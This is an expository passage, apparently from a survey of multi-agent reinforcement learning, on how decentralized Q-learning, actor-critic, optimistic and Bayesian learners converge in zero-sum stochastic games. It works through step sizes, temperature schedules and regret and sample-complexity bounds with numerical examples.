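Without the division, she would correct each entry as often as she happened to play the action. An action with probability 0.95 would follow player 2's strategy nineteen times as fast as one with probability 0.05. With the division, the entry for i changes with probability π(i), and the change is proportional to α/π(i). The two factors cancel, and the expected change per visit is

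α · [ Σⱼ π²(j|s) Q̂(s,i,j) − L̂(s,i) ]

for every action.

Consider the stage game of Open with q = 1 and its entries held fixed at 2, 4, 4 and 0. If player 2 plays Left with probability x, Top is worth 4 − 2x and Bottom 4x. Suppose that he has long played x = 0.9, so that her entries are 2.2 and 3.6, and that he then shifts to x = 0.3. She plays Bottom 95 percent of the time and, to keep the arithmetic simple, goes on doing so. Here are her expected entries after enough visits for the α's to add up to 1:

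| | Top | Bottom | Probability of Left implied by Top | Probability of Left implied by Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | 2.26 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| With division | 2.96 | 2.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The division makes both entries imply the same opponent strategy, playing Left 52 percent of the time, which is about what a fictitious player would believe after the same visits. Without it, the entries imply two different strategies.

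The convergence proof depends on this agreement. Let π̂² be the weighted average of player 2's past strategies, with the same step sizes α. On the timescale of these steps, L̂ and Q̂π̂² move toward the same target at the same rate, so the difference between them decays like e^(−t). Whatever values player 1's table starts with, it therefore approaches the table she would have if she held a belief about her opponent's strategy, even if she never explicitly forms one. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues add the square of this difference to the Lyapunov function from the earlier work on fictitious play. The rest of that function again limits how far the players' value estimates can be from summing to zero, with one extra term for the temperature.

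Ozdaglar and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee of convergence without the division, even when the players repeat a single zero-sum matrix game.

### What the division costs

Corrections for a rare action are infrequent but very large. If the entry is already correct and the target has variance σ², the noise variance per visit is σ²/π(i) before multiplying by α². An action with probability 0.01 therefore has fifty times the noise variance of one with probability ½.

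The entry for every action reflects roughly the last 1/α visits to the state. With α = 0.001, that is about 1,000 visits, during which she plays an action of probability ½ about 500 times and an action of probability 0.01 about ten times. Suppose that the target for Bottom is 4 or 0 with equal probability. Its entry then fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.06 if she plays Bottom with probability ½, and 0.46 if she plays it with probability 0.01.

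A step size based on the action's own count, as in the Q-table of a fictitious player, would average all her samples of that action, but the entry would lag behind player 2's strategy. The division makes the entries update at equal speed but adds noise, which grows as exploration fades.

The cap at 1 prevents an update from overshooting its target. Lowering the temperature in the first example from 1 to ½ reduces Bottom's probability to 0.083, so the uncapped step is 0.1/0.083 = 1.2. That step would move the entry from 1.6 past the target to 4.48, although no value in this game exceeds D = 4. With the cap, the entry moves to 4. In general, the cap makes every new entry a weighted average of two numbers between −D and D, so all entries stay in that range.

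The cap also makes the speeds unequal, so the proof needs the cap to stop taking effect. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues show that this happens after a finite number of visits. In their simulation with a starting temperature of 0.07, the worst-case guarantee begins after about 10⁵⁴ visits. With a starting temperature of 5, it would begin after 36.

### A temperature with a positive limit

Softmax probabilities maximize the expected payoff plus τ times the strategy's entropy, which measures how evenly the strategy spreads probability over the actions. Entropy lies between 0 and ln|A¹|, so a softmax player loses at most τ·ln|A¹| in expected payoff compared with a best response. With τ = 0.02 and four actions, the loss is less than 0.03.

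Because of this loss, players using individual Q-learning settle away from the Nash equilibrium even in a single matrix game. They reach what Ozdaglar and colleagues call a Nash distribution, a pair of strategies that are softmax responses to each other. In the fixed stage game of Open, Top and Left each have probability 0.667 at the Nash equilibrium. In the Nash distribution, their probabilities are 0.677 and 0.654 at τ = 0.1, and 0.689 and 0.534 at τ = 1.

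In a stochastic game, the loss feeds into the values of other states. Suppose that the temperature falls to a limit τ* above zero. Some sequence of joint actions must lead from any state to any other, and the α's must have a finite sum of squares. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues then prove that, with probability 1, the error of every value estimate is in the limit at most

τ* · ln(|A¹||A²|) · (2+λ−λγ) / ((1−λγ)(1−γ)),

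where λ is any number slightly above 1. The Nash gap of the averaged strategies π̂ is also at most a constant times τ*·ln(|A¹||A²|).

Their first simulation uses τ* = 0.0002, γ = 0.6 and three actions per player, with payoffs between −1 and 1. With λ close to 1, the theorem guarantees value errors of at most 0.007 and bounds each player's possible gain by about 0.05. For γ = 0.8, four actions and τ* = 0.02, the value bound is already 3, in a game whose values lie between −5 and 5. As γ approaches 1, the value bound grows like 1/(1−γ)² and the bound on the gain like 1/(1−γ)³.

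### A temperature that falls to zero

To remove the error, the temperature has to vanish, but the smallest action probabilities then vanish too and the noise in the corrections grows. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues balance the two with the schedule mentioned earlier, whose exact form is

1/τ_c = 1/τ₁ + (ρ_α ρ / 4D) · ln c,

where τ₁ is the starting temperature, α_c = c^(−ρ_α), and ρ is a constant between 0 and 2 − 1/ρ_α. The temperature falls like 1/ln c.

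Putting this into the softmax floor gives each action a probability of at least

(1/|A¹|) · exp(−2D/τ₁) · c^(−ρ_α ρ/2).

With the simulation's ρ_α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.7, the floor falls like c^(−0.315). The largest possible normalized step, α_c divided by this floor, falls like c^(−0.585). Its square falls like c^(−1.17), which has a finite sum, as the proof requires. In general, the floor may fall like c^(−κ) for any κ below ρ_α − ½. For ρ_α = 0.9 this limit is 0.4, far below the κ = 1 at which her own actions would stop recurring.

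This condition looks stricter than necessary. The proof bounds the noise by the sum of (α_c/π)², as if a large correction occurred at every visit. The correction occurs only with probability π, so its variance is of order α_c²/π. Using this variance in the bound would allow κ up to 2ρ_α − 1, twice the current limit.

A larger ρ_α allows faster cooling, but it also brings the two speeds closer together, since the ratio β/α is c^(ρ_α−1) when β_c = 1/c. The table below uses D = 2.5, as in the simulation, and assumes a very high starting temperature.

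| ρ_α | κ must be below | Temperature after 1 million visits, at that limit | β/α after 1 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 36 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

When all values lie between −2.5 and 2.5, a player with a temperature of 36 acts almost at random. At ρ_α = 0.9 she plays more sensibly, but after a million visits her values still move a quarter as fast as her local Q-function, and that ratio falls to a tenth only after 10¹⁰ visits.

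The lag between counters makes the problem worse, because a state's local Q-function depends on the value estimates of other states, which may have had fewer visits and therefore larger steps. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues require roughly the same condition on β_⌊mc⌋/α_c as in fictitious play. They also require the number of visits until this ratio is small to grow no faster than a power of the required precision, because the time between two visits to a state is random and occasionally long. With α_c = c^(−0.9) and β_c = 1/c, the ratio is c^(−0.1)/m and the power is 10.

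By the theorem, if the algorithm uses these step sizes and every sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, the value estimates converge with probability 1 to the exact equilibrium values, and the Nash gap of π̂ goes to zero.

The proof step that approximates the updates by a differential equation needs more care in this case. It uses a theorem that requires the right-hand side of the equation to be Lipschitz (to have bounded slope). The slope of a softmax response grows like 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, so the condition holds when τ stays above a positive constant and fails when τ goes to zero. The differential inclusions used for fictitious play allow sudden jumps between best responses and could probably handle the case where τ goes to zero.

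Both schedules appear in the simulations, which have five states and average over 20 runs. These are the temperatures:

| Visits to a state | Positive limit, 0.0002 | Limit zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.067 |
| 1 million | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 1 billion | 0.00025 | 0.064 |

The temperature that goes to zero in theory hardly changes in practice, and after about 700,000 visits it is the higher of the two. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues say that they chose the starting temperatures "to generate aesthetic plots". Their value estimates came close to the equilibrium values under both schedules. For the schedule that goes to zero, this shows that a constant temperature of about 0.07 does little harm in such a game, although the bound for that temperature would allow an error of more than 2. The result hardly tests what happens as the temperature vanishes.

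### Actor-dual-critic dynamics

In decentralized Q-learning, a player's current strategy can change abruptly when her entries change, and only the average of her past strategies is sure to approach equilibrium. Donmez and colleagues give the strategy a table of its own. The method belongs to the actor-critic family, in which an "actor" stores how the player behaves and a "critic" estimates how well that works. Each player has one actor and two critics:

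| Table | Update at stage k | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Fast critic, L̂(s,i) | for the last state and action only: toward r + γ v̂(s'), with the step divided by π(i\|s) | (k+1)^(−ρ₁) |
| Actor, π(·\|s) | for every state: toward the ε-greedy response to L̂(s,·) | (k+1)^(−ρ₂) |
| Slow critic, v̂(s) | for every state: toward Σᵢ π(i\|s) L̂(s,i) | 1/(k+1) |

The exponents satisfy ½ < ρ₁ < ρ₂ < 1. The ε-greedy response is the best response with random exploration at rate ε.

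In decentralized Q-learning, a player responds quickly, and her entries average over her opponent's varying responses. Here the strategies themselves are running averages and change slowly, so the fast critic has time to measure how each action does against player 2's current strategy. The entries the actor uses are therefore almost exact, and its update is close to ordinary fictitious play in the stage game. The slow critic then updates using strategies that are already near an equilibrium of the current stage game.

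The ε-greedy response limits the noise. The actor starts with the uniform strategy and only moves toward strategies that give each action at least ε/|A¹|, so its probabilities never fall below that. Dividing by these probabilities therefore multiplies the variance by at most |A¹|/ε at any stage. With ε = 0.002 and three actions, as in the paper's experiments, this bound is 1,500. Donmez and colleagues don't cap the normalized steps. They point out that these steps drop below 1 after finitely many stages, which keeps the estimates bounded. For ρ₁ = 0.6, the steps are certain to be below 1 after about 200,000 stages.

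All three step sizes depend on the stage number, not on how many times the game has visited a state. The division corrects for how often a player takes an action but not for how often the game is in a state, so entries for a state that comes up in 1 percent of stages move a hundred times more slowly than if the game were always in that state. The assumption that every transition probability is positive limits this slowdown. If p₀ is the smallest transition probability, the game is in any given state with probability at least p₀ at every stage, whatever the players do, so no state's fast critic can slow down by more than a factor of 1/p₀.

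Under these conditions, the actor's strategies reach the approximate equilibrium described in the previous section, with a Nash gap of at most 2εR/(1−γ)² in the limit.

Donmez and colleagues focus on games in which all players have the same payoffs. They only sketch the proof for zero-sum games, because they expect convergence from the earlier results and space was short. The sketch relies on the claim that the fast critic tracks the opponent's current strategy. The part on identical interests argues this in detail without using the common payoffs, though under somewhat stricter conditions on the exponents. The sketch also cites earlier papers for the claim that the stage games become zero-sum. That seems safe, because both players value a state by what the current strategies earn, so any mismatch between their estimates goes to zero. The theorem is very likely right, but nobody has written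 out a complete proof for these exact rules.

The experiments compare the new method with decentralized Q-learning in random zero-sum games with three states, three actions and γ = 0.8. Over ten million stages and ten trials, the average Nash gaps of both methods fell to similar levels, and the new method's gap dropped below the theoretical limit of 0.1.

In this test, the actor's step size was (k+1)^(−0.95) and the slow critic's was 10/(k+1), capped at 1. The slow critic took larger steps than the actor throughout the run, the reverse of the order the theory asks for. Its steps were about 4.5 times as large at the end and would have stayed larger until stage 10²⁰. The constant 10 doesn't matter for the theorem, which is about the limit. The good results suggest that the method can work in small games when the two step sizes are comparable, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

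### Rational learning

Convergence when both players use the same learning rule does not establish what happens when the opponent behaves differently. Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2001 that a good learning rule should also be rational, meaning that its user converges to a best response whenever her opponent's strategy converges to a stationary one. Minimax-Q is not rational in this sense because it plays its equilibrium strategy against every opponent.

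Sayin, Zhang and colleagues derive rationality from their main theorem. Suppose that player 2's strategy converges to a fixed one. Player 1 never sees his actions, so for her they are another source of chance, like the draw of the next state. She faces a game with random payoffs and transitions whose probabilities converge, and the randomness only adds errors with mean zero. Adding an artificial opponent with a single action in every state makes this a two-player game to which the theorem applies. An equilibrium of this game is an optimal strategy for player 1.

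If her temperature goes to zero, her value estimates converge to the most she can earn against player 2's strategy. If it goes to a positive limit, the estimates again have an error proportional to the temperature, with ln|A¹| in place of ln(|A¹||A²|) because the invented opponent has only one action. For example, if player 2 plays Left 90 percent of the time in Open with q = 1, the most she can earn is 3.6, and a softmax player with τ = 0.1 gets within 0.001 of that. With τ = 1, she plays Top about 28 percent of the time and gets about 3.3.

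The result assumes that player 2's limiting strategy gives every action a positive probability, presumably because the reachability conditions involve both players' actions. If player 2 never plays some action, player 1 may be unable to reach some states alone and would then have no way to correct her estimates for them. In practice this matters little for the states that the players do reach.

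## How long learning takes

A proof of convergence with probability 1 does not bound how long a player must wait for the errors to become small. For example, the sequence 1/ln(ln n) converges to zero and falls to 0.5 after about 1,600 steps, but the number of steps it needs to reach 0.1 has more than 9,500 digits. The theorems on fictitious play and decentralized Q-learning guarantee that in almost every run the errors eventually stay small, but they do not bound when this happens. Sayin and colleagues leave such bounds to future work, and Doan wrote in 2024 that the finite-time complexity of decentralized Q-learning was completely unknown.

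Researchers have therefore learned about speed from simulations of these rules and from theorems about other rules, which they designed so that they could prove a rate.

### What the simulations measure

Sayin and colleagues simulated fictitious play in a single game with three states, four actions per player and γ = 0.8. They chose the payoffs and transitions at random but made some states better than others, so that a player may have to accept a lower payoff now to reach a good state. In the plots, both players' value estimates for each state approach the true equilibrium values, and the sum of the two players' estimates approaches zero.

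The Nash gap is not plotted, so one can't tell how much a player could gain by deviating from the beliefs. Accurate values also don't imply accurate Q-entries. The players in this game need about 470,000 stages on average to see every rare joint action once, so in a shorter run the values could be accurate while some Q-entries had never changed from their starting numbers. The logarithmic time axis is easy to misread because its last factor of ten contains 90 percent of the stages.

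Sayin, Zhang and colleagues averaged 20 runs of decentralized Q-learning in five-state games with γ = 0.6. The payoffs in state s were random numbers multiplied by exp(s²), then rescaled so that none exceeds 1. The factor for state 5 is about 8,000 times that for state 4. Nearly all large payoffs therefore arise in state 5, and in the other states the players mostly compete over whether the game goes there, which makes this a narrower test than five states would suggest.

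The spread between the runs shrank over time, which Sayin, Zhang and colleagues read as a sign of convergence with probability 1. The result is compatible with that, but a finite run cannot show whether the error goes to zero or levels off at a small value. They also tried a larger game with 20 states, ten actions per player and γ = 0.5, this time without the exponential factor. They plotted only one trial of it and only player 2's estimates, to keep the figure readable.

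Donmez and colleagues measured the Nash gap of their actor-dual-critic players, and it fell below the theoretical limit of 0.1. That limit is 2 percent of the largest possible gap, which is 5 when payoffs are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.8.

Their comparison with decentralized Q-learning is rougher, for three reasons.

- The actor-dual-critic gap is that of the strategies the players are currently using. Decentralized Q-learning has no table for the strategy, so Donmez and colleagues evaluated its average play instead.
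- They started decentralized Q-learning at a temperature of 10,000, and on their schedule it stays above 1 for the first 10,000 steps. With payoffs this small, such a player acts almost at random.
- They gave it step-size exponents of 0.95 and 1. These are so close that after three million visits the values still move about half as fast as the local Q-function.

With other settings the two curves might look quite different, especially early on.

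None of these experiments uses a γ above 0.8. At γ = 0.6, a payoff ten stages ahead is discounted to 0.6 percent of its value. Learning becomes much slower when γ is close to 1.

### How the step sizes set the speed

Suppose that all of a player's Q-entries are too high by the same amount. Her best responses are still correct, because adding a constant to a matrix doesn't change which row is best. But the offset shrinks slowly. As with the estimate for the state Won earlier, an update with step size β removes only the fraction β(1−γ) of it. With step sizes of 1/n, about n^(−(1−γ)) of the offset remains after every entry has had n updates. The same power of n limits how fast the bound on old errors shrinks in Donmez and colleagues' proof for games with identical interests.

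The table gives the number of updates per entry that reduce the offset tenfold.

| γ | Steps 1/n | Steps 1/n^(2/3) | Steps 1/(1+(1−γ)n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 117 | 16 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 47,000 | 94 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 5 billion | 600 | 90 |
| 0.99 | about 10^100 | 470,000 | 900 |

In the fictitious play simulation, with γ = 0.8, about a quarter of any common offset remains after 1,000 visits and about 6 percent after a million. With γ = 0.99, 87 percent would remain after a million. The offset affects the value estimates but not the Nash gap, so the same run can appear to converge slowly in a plot of the estimates and quickly in a plot of the gap.

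Even-Dar and Mansour showed in 2003 that the number of updates a single Q-learner needs can grow exponentially in 1/(1−γ) with step sizes of 1/n. With step sizes of n^(−ω), for ω between ½ and 1, it grows only polynomially.

The steps in the last column are a version of 1/n that takes the discount factor into account. Consider a state that always returns to itself and pays a noisy payoff. Writing out the updates with these steps gives an exact formula:

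errorₙ = (error₀ + sum of the n noise terms) / (1 + (1−γ)n).

The starting error shrinks like 1/n. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the remaining error is about σ/((1−γ)√n), which for γ = 0.99 and σ = 1 is still about 1 after 10,000 visits. Other step sizes can't do much better, because the player has to estimate an average payoff from n samples. The value of the state is that average times 1/(1−γ), so the estimation error is multiplied by the same factor.

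In a game, larger value steps also weaken the separation between values and beliefs. With γ = 0.99 and belief steps of (n+1)^(−0.51), these value steps are larger than the belief steps for about the first 12,000 visits, though the ratio of value steps to belief steps still goes to zero. Donmez and colleagues used steps of 10/(k+1) for their slow critic, which is 2/(1−γ) times the standard choice. They may have done so because a common offset then shrinks like k^(−2) instead of k^(−0.2).

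Choosing the faster step size also involves a trade-off between noise and lag. If the faster step size is n^(−a) and the slower one is 1/n, the variance of the noise in the fast estimate is of order n^(−a). The fast estimate lags behind the slow one by roughly the ratio of the step sizes, n^(a−1), so the squared lag is of order n^(2a−2). The variance and the squared lag balance at a = 2/3, where both are of order n^(−2/3). Doan reports this rate for the ordinary two-timescale method.

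Leaving out constants, an exponent of a = 2/3 gives noise and lag of 0.01 each after a million visits. With the 0.51 that Sayin and colleagues used for fictitious play, the noise is 0.03 and the lag 0.001, so noise is the main limit. With the 0.9 that Sayin, Zhang and colleagues used for decentralized Q-learning, the noise is 0.002 and the lag 0.25, so lag is the main limit. These figures are only a guide, because Doan's analysis does not cover zero-sum stochastic games.

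### Bounds for payoff-based learners

A finite-time bound gives an upper limit on the Nash gap after t stages. Some bounds apply to the average of all past strategies, while last-iterate bounds apply to the strategies the players use at stage t. Last-iterate bounds are harder to prove because averaging cannot smooth out fluctuations in the players' behavior.

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* proves that about 1/g² samples are enough for a gap of g, up to logarithmic factors and a "smoothing bias". For a game with one state, about 1/g samples are enough. The players learn in rounds. In each round, they hold their value estimates fixed for many stages while their strategies adapt, then update the values. A common offset in the values shrinks by the factor γ in each round, as in Shapley's method, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230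 rounds when γ = 0.99. This method requires both players to know when a round ends.

The smoothing bias is the distance between an equilibrium and the Nash distribution at which softmax players settle. In the fixed stage game of Open, player 1 could gain 0.25 by deviating from the Nash distribution at a temperature of 1, and 0.024 at a temperature of 0.1. More samples don't reduce these gains. Lowering the temperature does, but the players then try the worse-looking actions less often and need more samples to estimate them. The 1/g² bound therefore applies to the time to approach the softmax solution, and approaching a Nash equilibrium can take much longer.

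*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* removes the bias, but the number of samples rises to order g^(−8). Zhang (2026, not the Zhang who worked with Sayin) compares this result with three others in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. In all four, neither player sees the other's actions.

| Learning rule | What the bound covers | Gap after t stages | Factor in t that halves the gap |
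|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient steps (2021) | strategies at the end of the run, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 |
| Smoothed best responses (2024) | strategies at the end of the run, on average | t^(−1/8) | 256 |
| Uncoupled learning with bandit feedback (2023) | strategies at every stage, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0 | more than 512 |
| Zhang's rule (2026) | strategies at every stage, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 |

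The rates leave out logarithms and all factors that depend on the game, and they rest on different conditions. Three of the rules assume the bound L on expected travel times between states, described in the section on exploration. The smoothed best-response rule also excludes periodic games, and its bound is for one fixed distribution over starting states. Users of the first two rules must choose the parameters to suit the length of the run, and for the gradient rule they must also know a bound on L. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues point out that players using the gradient rule also have to coordinate on a series of moves in each iteration.

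The 2023 rule needs none of this advance information, but its constant grows like L^(2+1/ν). For L = 10, this factor is 1,000 when ν = 1 and 10¹² when ν = 0.1. The smaller ν brings the exponent closer to 1/9.

### How the fastest rule works

Zhang calls the new rule Adaptive Regularized TD Learning. For each state s, each player stores a strategy, a value estimate w(s) and a running average z(s). Values are multiplied by 1−γ, so they lie between 0 and 1, and w and z start at ½. A single regularization level τ starts high and falls over time. At each stage a player does the following.

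1. She draws an action from her strategy for the current state, and computes the target Y = (1−γ)r + γw(s'). Here r is player 1's payoff, which player 2 gets by changing the sign of his own.
2. She raises or lowers the probability of the action she took, depending on whether Y is above or below w(s). For a rare action, the change is roughly proportional to that probability, so a single payoff moves it only a little. A penalty that grows as any probability approaches zero, and a fixed minimum probability, stop her from abandoning an action.
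3. She moves z(s) a small step toward Y.
4. If every state has come up at least once since the values last changed, she moves each w(s) toward z(s), by no more than a small maximum amount, and lowers τ. She lowers it less when w and z are far apart.

The last step addresses the case where play visits one state much less often than the others. If the values changed at every stage, the stage game in that state could change many times between two visits. Here each state gets at least one strategy update before the stage games change again.

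When τ is small, the step sizes are proportional to τ² for z, τ³ for the strategies and τ⁴ for the values. The order from fastest to slowest is the same as for the actor-dual-critic players. Averaging at a rate of τ² leaves noise of order τ in z, so the players estimate the targets about as accurately as they currently need to.

The exponent ¼ also follows from the rates. Each time the values change, τ falls by a fraction of at most order τ⁴, because the values would lag behind a faster decline. Reaching a given τ therefore takes about τ^(−4) stages, so after t stages τ is of order t^(−1/4). The gap is proportional to τ and shrinks at the same rate.

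Zhang's players start from identical numbers, see the same states, and can both work out r, so they hold the same w, z and τ throughout without communicating. This avoids the mismatch that Sayin and colleagues have to control with their Lyapunov function. It also relies on the game being zero-sum and on both players following the rule from the same starting point. Zhang proves separately that a single player who uses the rule approaches a best response if her opponent's strategy converges.

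With its dependence on the game, the bound is

gap ≤ C · (|A¹|+|A²|) · (L+1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4) · (t+1)^(1/4)),

where C stands for an unspecified constant and logarithms. For four actions per player, γ = 0.8, L = 10 and C = 1, this is about 545/t^(1/4). The largest possible gap with payoffs between 0 and 1 is 5, so the bound carries no information for the first 140 million stages. It reaches 0.1 after about 900 trillion. The simulated players of Donmez and colleagues, who followed a different rule in slightly smaller games, got there in under ten million. The theorem holds for every game that meets its assumption, including games far worse than randomly drawn ones, and its proof is loose in places. It is useful for how the gap scales, and as a forecast for a particular game it is close to worthless.

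The exponent probably cannot be improved. Zhang cites a 2025 proof by Fiegel and colleagues that, in repeated matrix games, no pair of learners who see only their own payoffs can guarantee a last-iterate rate faster than t^(−1/4), with the error measured in mean square. This limit carries over to stochastic games because matrix games are stochastic games with one state. It does not apply to players who see each other's actions, as in fictitious play. Zhang cites two 2026 papers with faster rates for such players in matrix games.

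### Exploring where the estimates are uncertain

When a player explores uniformly with probability ε, her exploration is as likely to pick an action she has tried a million times as one she has tried twice. A player who keeps transition counts can tell how reliable each of her estimates is and use this to decide what to try.

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) develops a learning method called UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game) for a player who faces an arbitrary opponent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the players care about the long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum. The learner sees the states, her payoffs and the opponent's actions. Her regret after T stages is T times the value of the game per stage, minus her total payoff.

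The learner proceeds in phases. At the start of each phase she does three things, and then she plays.

1. She calculates the observed frequencies of the next states for every state and joint action, as in the counting method described earlier.
2. Around each set of frequencies she draws a confidence region, which contains all the transition probabilities that are still plausible given the number of observations.
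3. She looks for the most favorable game whose probabilities all lie in these regions, and computes the strategy that guarantees her the most in it. To do so, she solves an extended game in which player 1 chooses the transition probabilities, within the regions, along with her action.
4. She plays this strategy until some joint action in some state has come up as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together. Then a new phase begins.

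Phases get longer as the counts grow, so with three states and 16 joint actions, a learner plans at most about a thousand times in a million stages.

Here is the second step for the state Open with q = ½, in a version where the players restart from Open after Won or Lost. Suppose the players have chosen Top and Left 100 times, and the game stayed in Open 50 times and went to Lost 50 times. For a million stages and an error probability of 5 percent, Wei and colleagues' formulas allow a probability of up to 0.25 for a move to Won, although the learner has never seen one. The most favorable probabilities are then 0.25 for Won, 0.5 for Open and 0.25 for Lost. After 10,000 observations, again split equally between Open and Lost, the formulas allow at most 0.002 for Won, and the most favorable model is close to the truth.

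Optimism makes the learner explore without any random moves. The true game almost certainly lies in the confidence regions, so the value of the most favorable game is at least as high as the true value. If her model is roughly right, she earns about that much or more. If she earns less, the transitions must differ from those her model predicts, and observing them shrinks the regions.

Player 1 can't explore freely, because player 2 chooses the column. If he never plays Left in the state Open, she never learns the transition probabilities for Top and Left there. This doesn't hurt her, because her regret depends only on the payoffs she earned against him. A player who moves at random with probability ε, in contrast, keeps losing payoff on moves whose only purpose is to learn such probabilities.

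### What the optimistic learner is guaranteed

Wei and colleagues need an assumption about reachability, because otherwise the opponent could trap the learner in a bad state that she entered before she had learned to avoid it. They prove two bounds in terms of A, the number of joint actions, and D, a bound on the expected travel time between states.

| Assumption | Bound on the regret, without logarithms |
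|---|---|
| Whatever both players do, the game gets from any state to any other in at most D stages on average | D³S⁵A + DS√(AT) |
| Whatever player 2 does, player 1 has some way to get there in at most D stages on average | (DS²AT²)^(1/3) |

The example with restarts fails the stronger assumption, because the game never reaches Won if player 1 always chooses Top and player 2 always chooses Left. It still meets the weaker one. If player 1 chooses Top and Bottom with equal probability, each visit to Open leads to Won with probability ½ and to Lost with probability at least ¼, whatever player 2 does.

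For S = 3, A = 16 and D = 10, with constants set to 1, the regret bound under the weaker assumption is about 0.11 per stage after a million stages and 0.024 after a hundred million. The bound on total regret under the stronger assumption grows more slowly with T but includes a fixed term of 3.9 million, so it is lower only after about 400 million stages.

No method can have a regret below order √(DSAT), a limit that Wei and colleagues take from the single-learner case. Their bound is larger by about √(DS), which is 5.5 in this example. They also quote a limit of S·A/(g²(1−γ)³) samples for a single learner with discounted payoffs, where A counts only the learner's actions. This limit also applies to stochastic games, because a game in which the opponent has only one action is a one-player problem. For three states, four actions and g = 0.1, it is about 150,000 samples at γ = 0.8 and 1.2 billion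 at γ = 0.99.

To find an equilibrium, rather than achieve low regret against an arbitrary opponent, Wei and colleagues control both players during training. Player 1 picks her optimistic strategy, and player 2 then picks an optimistic reply to it. This training produces a near-optimal strategy only for player 1, so they repeat it with the roles exchanged to produce one for player 2. Under the weaker assumption, extended so that player 2 can also reach every state, this takes about DS²A/g³ samples for an error of g per stage.

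In the example, with g = 0.1, that is 1.4 million stages. For R-Max, the earlier optimistic method, the figure is D³S²A/g⁶, or 144 billion, and its user also has to know g and a mixing time in advance. An error of 0.1 per stage corresponds roughly to a discounted gap of 0.5 at γ = 0.8, where the bound for Zhang's rule is over a trillion stages. This comparison is loose because the criteria differ, but it gives some idea of how much seeing both actions and coordinating the exploration can shorten learning.

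### Sampling a game instead of assuming the best one

Searching the confidence regions for the most favorable game takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* replaces the search with a random draw. Two players repeatedly play an H-stage game. Each starts with a prior distribution over possible transition probabilities and payoffs and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, each player draws one game from her current distribution, computes an equilibrium of it by working backward from the last stage, and plays her part of that equilibrium for the whole episode. Her draws, and therefore her behavior, vary a lot while she has little data. As data accumulate, the draws concentrate near the true game, and she stops exploring without having to set an exploration rate.

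The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the sampled game has the same distribution as the true one. So the value she expects from her sampled game is on average equal to the true value, and her regret comes down to how differently the two games behave under the strategies in use. This difference shrinks with the counts. For K episodes, the expected regret is at most

37 · H · S · √(|A¹||A²|·K·H · ln(S|A¹||A²|KH)).

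The constants in the bound are explicit. With ten stages, three states and four actions per player, the bound falls below the worst possible regret after about 11 million episodes. It holds against any opponent, and also when both players sample.

The players need more information than under most of the rules above. Both must see every state, both actions and the payoffs so that they hold the same distribution, although they draw their games independently. The guarantee is an average over the prior, so it doesn't cover a player whose prior is badly wrong. In experiments with a predator and its prey on a grid, the regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, and the method compared well with a version of fictitious play.

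*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* also cites a bound for learners who cannot see the opponent's actions, which grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

### Optimism without a model, and stopping early

A learner can be optimistic without storing transition counts. In optimistic Q-learning, she adds a bonus to each target, and the bonus shrinks as the Q-table entry being updated gets more observations. Entries with few observations then look better than they are, so she tries them. In 2020, Bai, Jin and Yu introduced such methods for self-play in games with fixed-length episodes.

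The guarantees have restrictions. Sayin and colleagues say that related work on episodic games requires the players to coordinate, which may not be in each player's own interest. According to Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, a version that does not need the opponent's actions can return an approximate equilibrium, but the resulting strategies depend on more than the current state. Zhang adds that results of this kind apply to averages or mixtures of past strategies. The strategies used along the way need not come close to equilibrium.

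In large games, training stops long before the players have tried every move. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025) study the effect of this in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, for games where only one player moves in each state. Suppose that one of player 1's moves gives player 2 a winning reply, but no training game has included that reply. The reply's entry in the Q-table still has its starting value, perhaps 0, so the move looks harmless. Player 1 will choose it and lose to anyone who finds the reply. Anderson and colleagues prove that after unfinished training, the values in the table can be higher than the payoffs its strategy guarantees.

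Their remedy is to guide the exploration with a list of known opponent strategies. If the training covers the states and actions that come up against those opponents, the final table gives payoffs that player 1 can count on against each of them. They demonstrate this on Atlatl, a strategy game with too many states to explore in full. An opponent outside the list can still find a reply that the training missed.
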